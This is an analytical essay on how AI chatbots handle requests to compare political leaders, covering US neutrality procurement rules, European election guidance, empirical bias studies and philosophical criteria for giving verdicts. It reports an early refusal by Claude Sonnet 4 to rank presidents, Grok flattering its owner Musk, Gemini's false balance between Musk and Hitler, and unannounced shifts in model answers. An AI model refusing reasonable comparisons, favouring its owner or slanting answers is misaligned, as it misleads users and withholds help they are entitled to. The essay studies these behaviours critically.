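The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis. They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers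 unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of a dogma, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Vought left the example out when he restated the principle.

The exception for prompted judgments seems to allow a verdict for either man when someone asks "Who was better, Reagan or Obama?" The ban covers only what developers do intentionally, so a developer hasn't broken it if a model rates one party's presidents poorly because of the text it learned from. An official might still argue that the model isn't neutral. Truth-seeking helps when comparing Lincoln with Buchanan, but it does little when comparing Reagan with Obama, because that dispute is mostly about how much each fact should count.

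The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It doesn't cover someone using ChatGPT at home. Vought exempted national security systems, although he encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. He also exempted models that agencies acquire under free open-source licenses, and AI that contractors use for their own administration. A developer could give the government a separately configured model, but if it finds one set of rules cheaper to maintain, the order could affect the answers everyone gets. Politics in Washington probably isn't the only reason for the companies' neutrality rules, since OpenAI's "Seek the truth together" principle dates from February 2025, five months before the order.

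Vought mostly asks for disclosure. An agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Depending on how it plans to use the model, the agency can ask for more, including the results of tests with pairs of political prompts and the instructions for handling questions where information is "subject to individual interpretation", as it is in the Reagan and Obama question. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

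If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office decides otherwise.

### What changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare its first two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. It also barred an AI system from refusing to answer because of the company's own discretionary policies. Under that term, a model that followed its developer's rules and declined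 to compare two candidates could have put the vendor in breach.

The June draft dropped the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI but was stricter about neutrality. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and GSA listed possible sources of slant, including the choice of training data and the system prompt. The government could run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, and had to reveal them only if it used the results against the contractor. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, and that the neutrality principles were one of the disputed points.

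The final clause requires much less. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use of the model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies, so a vendor can't use its own guidelines as a defense.

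The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. Harper reports that on 20 October John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy, sent out templates for writing the principles into contracts and noted that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. Military buyers can adapt the wording to each purchase. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Army may therefore have to meet two different standards.

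Vought described the policy as "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. There is a reasonable case for the policy, since the government can specify what it buys, and a civil servant who asks for a summary of a president's record shouldn't unknowingly get one shaped by the developer's politics. The disclosure requirements would help prevent that whichever party held the White House.

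Critics object mainly to the vagueness of the rules. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes several reactions to the final text. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts but called the underlying requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content ideological to justify rejecting a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

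The critics seem right about the wording. Suppose an agency's chatbot reports that scholars ranked Trump below Buchanan in 2024. An official could call that ideological content, and the vendor could reply that it accurately describes a survey. The vendor has the better argument, particularly if the user asked for the ranking, since an answer to a question is hardly unsolicited. But the government decides what to test for and can suspend the model while the dispute is unresolved. The worry about officials is plausible, since Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records over answers to a question his office considered factual.

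### Voting advice in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and allow for human oversight, among other duties. A tool built to give voting advice could well qualify, but a general chatbot that compares two candidates on request may not, because its developer can say it never intended the product for that use.

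The Dutch data protection authority took a stricter position in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. It tested four chatbots and found that they recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA in more than half of cases. It warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and urged developers to prevent their chatbots from giving it. Google's restriction on election questions would meet that request. A model following OpenAI's rules could also meet it by explaining what each party proposes without recommending one, but those rules would not let it refuse to discuss the election.

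## What do current models do when asked?

Researchers have often asked chatbots about taxes, immigration and the death penalty, but seldom which of two leaders was better. In the few direct tests, most models that answered put Trump below other recent presidents, though the wording of the question affected whether they answered. The policy tests are larger and better designed, but a model's answers on policy are a poor guide to how it will compare people.

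### The Missouri prompt in other words

In July 2025 the software developer Bob Matsuoka reran the question that had led to the Missouri letters. Strom reports in *How NOT to test AI models* that Matsuoka used four phrasings and named the five presidents in three ways: by surname alone, with their party, and with their years in office. He repeated each combination, for hundreds of runs in all. The models put Trump last or next to last, except Grok 3, which put him first.

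Matsuoka's rerun is better evidence than MRC Free Speech America's single round of answers. It suggests that Trump's low ranking and Grok's exception didn't depend on how the question was worded. But all of his versions kept antisemitism as the criterion without defining it. Strom gives no figures for the separate phrasings, so readers can't tell whether adding the parties changed anyone's ranking. Strom also wrongly writes that every chatbot in the original test ranked Trump last, so the summary deserves some caution.

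Claude Sonnet 4 at first declined to rank anyone, citing "complex factors and subjective interpretations". After Matsuoka supplied historical records, policy frameworks and a set of criteria, it produced detailed rankings. Strom admired the refusal, which does suit a prompt that doesn't specify criteria. But a user who supplies the criteria has largely chosen the order. If the criteria had been the embassy move and the Abraham Accords, Trump would presumably have ranked near the top.

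### Four administrations, scored action by action

Vasilyev's *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), the most thorough recent test, had chatbots score 40 actions of the Obama, Biden and two Trump administrations but did not ask for a ranking. The five setups were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. Each scored the whole list twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026.

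The models were asked to rate how much each action would help or harm the US population over 50 years, on a scale from −5 to +5. A score of +3 or −3 meant roughly 10,000 to 50,000 lives, or 0.3% to 1% of national income. The models were also told to judge every action on its own merits and ignore any overall view of the administration.

Averaging the scores still produces a ranking, and it was the same for all five setups: Obama (+2.65 on average), Biden (+2.04), Trump's first term (−0.67) and Trump's second term (−2.95). When two setups scored the same action on the same day, they disagreed about whether it did good or harm in about 4% of cases. They disagreed most about Trump's reshaping of the federal courts, which received scores from −5 to +5.

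Political scientists ranked the three men in the same order as the models did in 2024, and so did the Republicans among them. The order alone is therefore weak evidence that the models lean left. No academic survey has covered Trump's second term yet, so the models' very low score for it can't be checked the same way. The models' reported confidence was also lower for that term than for Obama's actions.

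The averages also depend on the list of actions, which Vasilyev chose with help from Claude Opus 5, one of the models in the test. The list omits the Abraham Accords and the First Step Act, a criminal justice reform that Trump signed in 2018, and it describes his response to the pandemic as "downplaying of the virus". The nine actions from Trump's first term add up to about −6 points. Adding two actions with a generous score of +3 each would bring his average to about zero, but he would need more than 25 such actions to pass Biden. The choice of actions could therefore explain why Trump's first term scored below zero, but it is unlikely to explain why it scored below Biden's.

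Each action also carried the name of its administration, and Vasilyev did not test whether the scores would change without the names. When a chatbot refused to answer, Vasilyev ran the prompt again, so the scores don't show how often these models refused. Agreement among the setups doesn't prove they are right either, because three of the five run on Anthropic's models, and models that learned from similar text may share mistakes.

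The answers also changed when companies altered their services, so a test result can go out of date within a week even if the model's name stays the same. On 27 September, Vasilyev's Mistral account moved to a new version of the product. Its scores then moved closer to zero, and its average confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, scoring 8% to 14% of the actions as zero, compared with at most 2.5% on the other days. Anthropic had published no change to the model's system prompt, so users had no way of knowing that anything had changed.

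### Forced choices and favorites

Models disagree more when they must choose between two labels. The AI vendor Opper had six models from 2026 vote on whether Trump is one of the worst presidents in American history. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted yes and wrote about institutional stability and democratic norms. Claude Opus 4.7, GLM 5.1 and Grok 4.20 voted no, citing policy achievements or the need for more historical distance. One vote per model is only anecdotal evidence, but the split fits Vasilyev's results better than it seems to, because a model can rate Trump's record poorly and still not label him one of the worst presidents.

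An earlier test comparing candidates found more agreement. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues in which 18 models leaned toward Biden over Trump. The lean was stronger after the models were trained to be assistants, so the text they first learned from can't be the only cause.

In the one-word test of July 2025, which asked whether various leaders were good, Grok answered "No" for every left-of-center world leader on the list and tended to favor Republican presidents like Lincoln and Reagan, according to NewsBusters. DeepSeek refused to answer about Xi Jinping, probably more because its makers are in China, where criticizing him is risky, than because of any doubt about how to judge him.

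Sometimes a model avoids a comparison that almost nobody finds hard. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, which was an extreme case of false balance. A model that treats every comparison of people as a matter of taste will give more answers like it.

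Grok had the opposite problem in November 2025, when it rated its owner, Elon Musk, above people with much stronger claims. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a nonprofit's demonstration comparing models' answers, includes Grok's claim that Musk was "smarter than Einstein" among its examples of things going wrong. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* reported that almost all of the 20 models in the demonstration named Mahatma Gandhi as their favorite person, while the latest Grok models always named Musk. The most likely cause is something xAI did, intentionally or not, in Grok's training or instructions. Users have particular reason to be wary of a chatbot's verdict on anyone who owns, funds or regulates the company behind it.

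The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* measures such preferences more systematically. Its researchers give a model thousands of pairs of prominent people and ask which of the two it would rather work for, trusts more, cares about more, or would like to see gain influence. They drop refusals and present every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favor whichever name comes first. The resulting rankings measure liking and trust, not merit in office. A model could reasonably rank Carter above Reagan on trust and still rate Reagan the better president, much as experts admire Carter's integrity but rank him low overall.

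### Candidates in a current race

ChatGPT now almost never tells people whom to vote for, according to the best test so far. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers in the last days before the 2026 midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and used a browser extension to send questions through their accounts. In one question, the user named the cost of living as the top concern and asked whom to support for the Senate in Texas. Even when users named a concern like this, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

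The researchers asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which weren't told which answers had used memory, then scored the slant of each answer from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican). With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale.

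That is a very small shift, but it is an average, and some answers changed a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. ChatGPT's answers also vary without memory, so one example proves little, and the Princeton figures are preliminary. Still, most audits use fresh accounts or send questions to the model through code, so they would miss this effect. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and think the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized.

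Other chatbots have been less careful. In the Dutch data protection authority's October 2025 test, they made many recommendations, and during a Missouri primary, one chatbot switched its recommendation from Lakins to Lloyd.

The largest study of candidates dates from the 2024 campaign and is now mainly of historical interest. MIT researchers put questions to twelve models almost daily and collected 16 million answers. Over the race, the models came to associate Kamala Harris more with words like "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy", according to Fortune (2025). The models had guardrails against predicting the winner, but the researchers inferred a prediction by asking which candidate's voters were more representative of all voters. Answers also shifted when a user wrote "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Vasilyev notes that some of the changes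 over time were sudden, and only some of those coincided with a known model update.

### Policy questions

Tests that use policy questions mostly find that chatbots lean left. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers for slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by xAI's, and rated Google's close to neutral.

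When the researchers told a model to be neutral, people found its answers less biased and better, and were more willing to trust it. Hall repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025 and described the results in Free Systems. People of each party rated answers that leaned their way higher than people of the other party did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated neutral answers clearly higher than slanted ones.

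This is some reason to prefer a report of views when someone asks about Reagan and Obama, but the evidence is indirect. Hall and his colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate an answer about who was the better president. They chose issues like school vouchers and the death penalty, where people agree about many of the facts and differ over values. Hall also warned that an answer people find neutral may be factually wrong. Raters might approve of a carefully balanced comparison of Lincoln and Buchanan that misleads them.

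In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

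Phan and Kim's team came closer to testing comparisons of people, using 50 pairs of opposed subjects that included Obama and Reagan, Bernie Sanders and Trump, and Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz, along with pairs of ideas and institutions. They asked each model to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. One AI judge then scored how evenly the model treated the two subjects in tone and framing, and how helpful each answer was. For one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and instead offered a much milder critique of particular laws and movements.

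| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post test) | Even tone across pairs (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness across pairs (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus | 43% (version 4.8) | 39.3% (version 4.7) | 64.3% (version 4.7) |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

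Gemini and GPT-5.5 are at opposite ends of the Post's results but did almost equally well on even tone. Grok did fairly well in the Post's test but worst on even tone. A model can learn to present both sides of a policy debate and still write more warmly about the political figures one side admires.

A low score for even tone isn't always a fault. One of the pairs is the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the antisemite Nick Fuentes, and a model that writes about both in the same tone isn't necessarily being fair. When the team added Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its score for even tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

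### What policy answers can't predict

Policy tests can reveal habits that would also matter in a comparison, such as giving only one side's arguments or adjusting to the user's party, but they can't be used to predict which president a model would choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, voted to call Trump one of the worst presidents. Hall's raters also found Google's models the least slanted in spring 2025, a few weeks before Gemini ranked Trump last on antisemitism.

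A model's answers to one kind of policy question don't predict its answers to another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. On the questionnaire, the models leaned left of center, as in earlier studies. But when Barmettler had models vote on referenda, they agreed most with two centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referenda, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A questionnaire that can't predict votes on actual laws is unlikely to predict a judgment of Reagan, which also involves his character, his competence and what happened while he was in office.

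How far left or right Grok appears depends on the test. Hall's raters in late summer 2025 considered it the most left-leaning of the major models. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a third test, from May 2026, in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly favored the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left. Grok also made at least one factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, compared with about 36% for the four chatbots together. The three tests used different questions, versions of Grok and ways of scoring, so their results may all be correct.

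The language of a question also affects the answer. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic, the models wrote passages in favor, passages against and passages meant to be neutral, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model.

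But the systematic part was only 12% of the variation. The other 88% came from differences among prompts on the same topic in the same language, such as the genre requested and the aspect mentioned. The study covered issues like climate change and gender, not individual people. If comparisons of presidents are nearly as sensitive to wording, we can learn very little about a model from a test with one prompt in one language, which is another reason to trust Matsuoka's rerun over the original.

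### Getting the order right and the size wrong

A model may correctly identify which of two parties cares more about an issue but misjudge how much either cares. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested this in seven models with eight parties in Japan and South Korea. Trained coders had measured what share of each party's manifesto dealt with each of ten issues. When asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, while always naming the same party would have been right 22% of the time. When asked how much one party stressed an issue, on a four-level scale, the models were right 22% of the time, while always giving the lowest level would have been right 38% of the time.

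This is probably because people write "this party is keener on welfare than its rivals" far more often than they write a percentage. When the prompt included the correct levels, the models' accuracy on the scale rose to 96%, so they could use the scale but had lacked the facts.

The finding applies only partly to presidents, because it concerns how much space a manifesto gives an issue, which coders can count in a way that nobody can count merit. A model's order of presidents can be checked against a particular survey or criterion, but not against an agreed answer about who was better. A model may still know how experts rank presidents. Its training data mentions many times that historians prefer Lincoln to Buchanan, and probably far less often that the gap was 77 points in 2024. So it may order presidents much as historians do even when the scores it quotes are invented. Unlike the manifesto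 figures, presidential ratings appear in news stories, so models may recall them more accurately, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Models can also misjudge what the public thinks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate the favorability ratings of the 2024 candidates. Many put Harris at 60% to 80% favorable or higher, when polls had her near even. The errors for Trump were smaller, at 5% to 10%, and their direction depended on the poll. The models were estimating other people's opinions, not giving their own, and the error may come from lopsided training text. But a user who asked what Americans thought of the two candidates would have got a slanted answer that looked like a factual report.

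### Where slant enters a comparison

An answer can favor one president even if it contains no false statements. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques that have this effect and note that each may be defensible on its own. The ones that matter most for comparing leaders involve emphasis, the choice of criteria, and omission.

Emphasis includes how much space each president gets and which point comes last. "Reagan signed a major arms treaty but left a much larger debt" and "Reagan left a much larger debt but signed a major arms treaty" contain the same facts but will leave most readers with different impressions. An answer also favors Carter if it states his successes as facts but hedges Reagan's as things that "supporters credit him with".

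The choice of criteria can determine the answer before the model considers any evidence. Vasilyev's prompt counted only effects on the United States. That is a common way to discuss US policy, but it would give a president almost no credit for saving a million lives abroad. A user can object to a criterion that the model states, but may not notice that the model is judging the presidents by the economy if it simply starts listing their economic results.

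Omission is the hardest kind of slant to spot, because nothing in the answer is wrong. Asked about the death penalty, one Alibaba model argued that abolition "promotes fairness" and left out victims' families and the question of deterrence. Hall's raters saw the answer as left-leaning. The gap was easier for them to notice because most Americans have heard the arguments about the death penalty many times. Far fewer could tell that a paragraph about Carter had left out Camp David.

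## When is a model justified in giving a verdict?

A plain verdict is sometimes the more honest answer, and withholding one doesn't make a model fair, since its answer can still favor one president without naming a winner. A verdict can be justified when the question names a criterion that facts settle, such as whose term saw the larger fall in unemployment. It can also be justified when one figure does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, because people who weigh the criteria differently will still rank the two in the same order.

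### Questions that facts settle

"Did unemployment fall further under Reagan or under Obama?" has an answer. The official rate fell 2.1 points under Reagan, from 7.5% in January 1981 to 5.4% in January 1989, and 3.1 points under Obama, from 7.8% in January 2009 to 4.7% in January 2017, so a model should say Obama. It could add that the comparison depends on the starting point. Unemployment rose early in both presidencies, and from its peaks of 10.8% in 1982 and 10.0% in 2009, it fell 5.4 points under Reagan and 5.3 under Obama.

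A model's verdict should answer only the question the user asked. If the user asks which of two presidents signed more laws, the model can count them and answer. But the count doesn't show which president achieved more, because it gives a law that names a post office the same weight as the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

"Who handled the economy better?" is harder, because it asks what the presidents caused. The Bulwark's *Ranking Presidents Is a Game, Not a Science*, an essay by a participant in Siena's 2022 survey, calls it "a modern expectation" that one person should answer for every boom and bust. The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates independently of the president, raised them in the early 1980s to stop inflation, and this caused much of the rise in unemployment under Reagan. Obama took office in the middle of a financial crisis. Economists still argue about how much Reagan's tax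 cuts and Obama's stimulus helped. A model can therefore give a verdict on the change in unemployment, but it should report the competing views on who deserves the credit.

### Dominance

Most people who ask which president was better have no single criterion in mind. If each criterion has a nonnegative weight *w*, and presidents A and B score *a* and *b* on it, then A's lead over B is the sum of *w* × (*a* − *b*) over all the criteria.

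- If *a* ≥ *b* on every criterion, no term in the sum is negative, so no choice of weights puts B ahead.
- If A leads on one criterion and B leads on another, putting all the weight on A's criterion puts A first, and putting it all on B's puts B first.

C-SPAN's *Total Scores/Overall Rankings* (2021) gives every president's average score on each of ten qualities, on a scale up to 100. Franklin Roosevelt scores at least as high as Theodore Roosevelt on every quality and higher on at least one, but Reagan and Obama each score higher than the other on at least one quality.

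| Quality | F. Roosevelt | T. Roosevelt | Reagan | Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public persuasion | 94.8 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 76.3 |
| Crisis leadership | 91.6 | 80.8 | 69.0 | 62.8 |
| Economic management | 75.4 | 75.0 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| Moral authority | 81.8 | 79.3 | 65.4 | 75.5 |
| International relations | 88.0 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| Administrative skills | 80.7 | 75.0 | 52.1 | 63.3 |
| Relations with Congress | 80.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 46.9 |
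| Vision and setting an agenda | 92.0 | 86.9 | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| Pursuit of equal justice | 66.2 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 78.2 |
| Performance in context of the times | 89.6 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 68.2 |

Reagan leads Obama on six of C-SPAN's ten qualities and by 17 points out of 1,000 overall. The overall lead depends on giving each quality 10% of the weight. If equal justice gets more than about 15% and the other nine share the rest equally, Obama comes out ahead. Sensible people would disagree about whether to give it that much, so these scores can't support a verdict on the two men.

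Some pairs come very close to dominance. In C-SPAN's scores, George W. Bush leads Trump on nine of the ten qualities and trails by half a point on economic management. Trump comes out ahead only if economic management gets more than 93% of the weight, and half a point is too small a difference to rely on. A model could reasonably treat such a close case as dominance, provided it attributes the scores to C-SPAN.

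Questions about the best or worst president ever are harder than questions comparing two presidents, because no president ranks first on every quality or last on every quality. Lincoln came first in all four C-SPAN surveys, but Washington outscores him on international relations and relations with Congress. Buchanan came last overall in 2021, but he outscores Herbert Hoover on economic management.

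The algebra assumes that a high score never counts against anyone. People who want presidents to do little might reject that assumption for "vision and setting an agenda", as the historian who praised Harding's "do-nothing" reputation presumably would. The result holds for weighted sums and for any other way of combining the scores in which doing better on one criterion never lowers the total.

A bigger weakness is that C-SPAN doesn't define the ten qualities it asks participants to score, and tells them to interpret the qualities as they see fit. Franklin Roosevelt's lead over Theodore Roosevelt on all ten therefore shows only how 142 people judged them. PragerU's respondents ranked Theodore 10th and Franklin 20th, according to The Washington Times. A model can say that C-SPAN's historians rated Franklin higher on every quality, but those ratings don't justify saying in its own voice that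 he was the better president.

The verdict that Lincoln was better than Buchanan passes a tougher test, because it holds however the qualities are weighted and whichever panel rates the two men. Lincoln leads by at least 52 points on all ten qualities. Academic Democrats, Republicans and independents all rate him more than 70 points higher, and PragerU's conservatives put him 2nd and Buchanan 41st. A model asked to compare the two should say that Lincoln was better and explain why.

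### What agreement among experts proves

Historians know far more than most people about what presidents did, but comparing them also requires judging how much those actions mattered. Historians can establish that Buchanan told Congress in December 1860 that states had no right to secede and that the federal government had no power to force them to stay. They can also say what else he might have tried. But their training doesn't make them authorities on how bad it is to let a country break up over slavery. The verdict against Buchanan is safe because nearly everyone today shares the values it depends on.

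Philosophers discuss a similar problem called moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says it is true. Most people will take a stranger's word for when a train leaves, but it would be odd to give up meat only because a wise friend said eating it was wrong. One explanation is that people should understand the reasons for their moral beliefs, and another person's word doesn't supply those reasons. Another is that moral experts are hard to identify, since we can't check their record as we can a weather forecaster's. Defenders of moral testimony reply that it makes sense to rely on someone else when we know we are biased or inexperienced.

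Both explanations are reasons for a model not to answer just "Reagan." Even a user who trusts the model's facts can't tell which values produced that answer. A verdict with reasons is better because the user can accept the facts and still disagree about their importance.

Some disputes about values may never end, however much the experts learn. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie contrasted such disputes with ordinary disagreements. People arguing over whether a picture is in oils or tempera at least agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people arguing over whether it is a work of art may not agree on what would make it one. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describe Gallie's thought experiment as a championship with no scoreboard. The team that plays best wins, but each team has its own style, and its supporters say that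 style is what the game is really about.

Presidential greatness fits most of Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. It is a term of praise for an achievement with several parts, and people who rank the parts differently know that others disagree with them. Gallie also thought such a concept starts from an example that all sides accept, and Washington comes close to being one. This helps explain why a contested concept can still have clear cases. If someone ranked Buchanan above Washington, we would wonder whether they were talking about greatness at all. So "greatness is subjective" is a poor reason for a model to refuse every comparison.

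Teachers face a similar choice when they decide which questions to teach as settled. The philosopher of education Michael Hand proposed an "epistemic criterion", under which teachers should present a question as controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. If the test were whether many people disagree, a large enough group of Holocaust deniers would make the Holocaust controversial. In *Revisited*, an essay for the 75th anniversary of the journal Educational Theory, Hand surveys the objections to his criterion and continues to defend it. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, defends it for what he calls "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments.

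Hand's criterion gives sensible results for presidents. Someone can prefer Reagan to Obama, or Obama to Reagan, without ignoring evidence or contradicting themselves, so a model should treat that comparison as controversial. A reasonable case for Buchanan over Lincoln is hard to imagine, and the comparison would not become controversial just because a few people preferred Buchanan. However, a developer could misuse the criterion by calling its political opponents unreasonable and presenting its own opinions as settled. Dominance gives some protection, because a developer who relies on it has to show that no plausible weights would reverse the ranking.

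Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, would leave more of the decision to the people who disagree. Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view. Among answers that equal shares of each side approve, the best is the one with the highest approval. If there is no real debate, he thinks the consensus answer is enough. He admits that the hardest part may be deciding which groups are significant enough to include.

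Hand and Stray would probably disagree about how a model should handle a popular belief that contradicts the evidence. Suppose a third of the country thought that unemployment had risen over Obama's two terms. Hand would have a model give the figures and treat the matter as settled, while Stray would probably want the answer to include the case those people make. Hand's approach seems better for questions of fact, because a user who wants the unemployment figures doesn't need an answer that both sides like. Stray's is more useful once the facts are clear and people still disagree about what matters.

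### Are rankings only a game?

The Bulwark's essay goes further and says that historians should enjoy presidential rankings "as a game only". Nobody can rerun a presidency under other conditions, and the attributes in Siena's survey are often vague. Siena's experts ranked Wilson 15th and Trump 16th for luck, although a pandemic struck during each man's presidency. The essay also argues that the surveys favor one type of president. Arthur Schlesinger Sr., who started them, took Franklin Roosevelt as his model, and energetic presidents have done well ever since. Polk, who provoked a war with Mexico, came 15th in the 2022 survey, while the restrained Coolidge came 32nd.

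The historian David Head made similar points in a column for the University of Central Florida. He compared ranking presidents with arguing about whether Michael Jordan or LeBron James was better at basketball. He thinks the rankings are closer to monuments than history, because they express what people value now. People in the early nineteenth century didn't expect a president to manage the economy, and nobody who truly pursued equal justice for enslaved people could have won an election before the Civil War. In Head's view, giving John Quincy Adams "a few more points" than Monroe for equal justice hides how little difference a president could make. The gap in C-SPAN's 2021 scores was 22 points, however, so the historians thought the two men differed a good deal even within those limits.

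These are good reasons to distrust small gaps and to avoid judging early presidents by modern duties, but they don't show that every ranking is arbitrary. In the 2024 Greatness Project survey by Rottinghaus and Vaughn, Democratic and Republican experts put the same four presidents at the top (Lincoln, Washington and the two Roosevelts) and the same five at the bottom (Buchanan, Andrew Johnson, Pierce, William Henry Harrison and Trump), though in different orders. This much agreement would be very surprising if the rankings only expressed each expert's politics.

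Agreement of this sort can also be a sign of dominance. Democratic and Republican experts presumably give different weights to civil rights, taxes and military strength. When both groups still prefer the same president by a wide margin, a likely explanation is that he did better on nearly everything that either group cares about. Another is that the experts had the same teachers and read the same books. Surveying more professors can't rule that out, but surveying people outside universities can help. PragerU's conservatives agree with the academics about Lincoln and Buchanan but disagree about Franklin Roosevelt. The case for a verdict is therefore much stronger when comparing Lincoln with Buchanan than in any comparison that depends on Roosevelt's standing.

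The Bulwark also gives an example of historians going beyond what they know. In March 2021, a group of them met President Biden to discuss how earlier presidents had dealt with crises. One of them, Michael Beschloss, later said that Biden had a chance to transform the country as Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson had. Inflation and a chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan followed, and the essay suggests that the group should have spent more time on Hoover, Ford and Carter. This shows that historians are poor forecasters, which is a reason to discount their ratings of sitting presidents, but it doesn't show that they are poor judges of the past.

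### The danger of false balance

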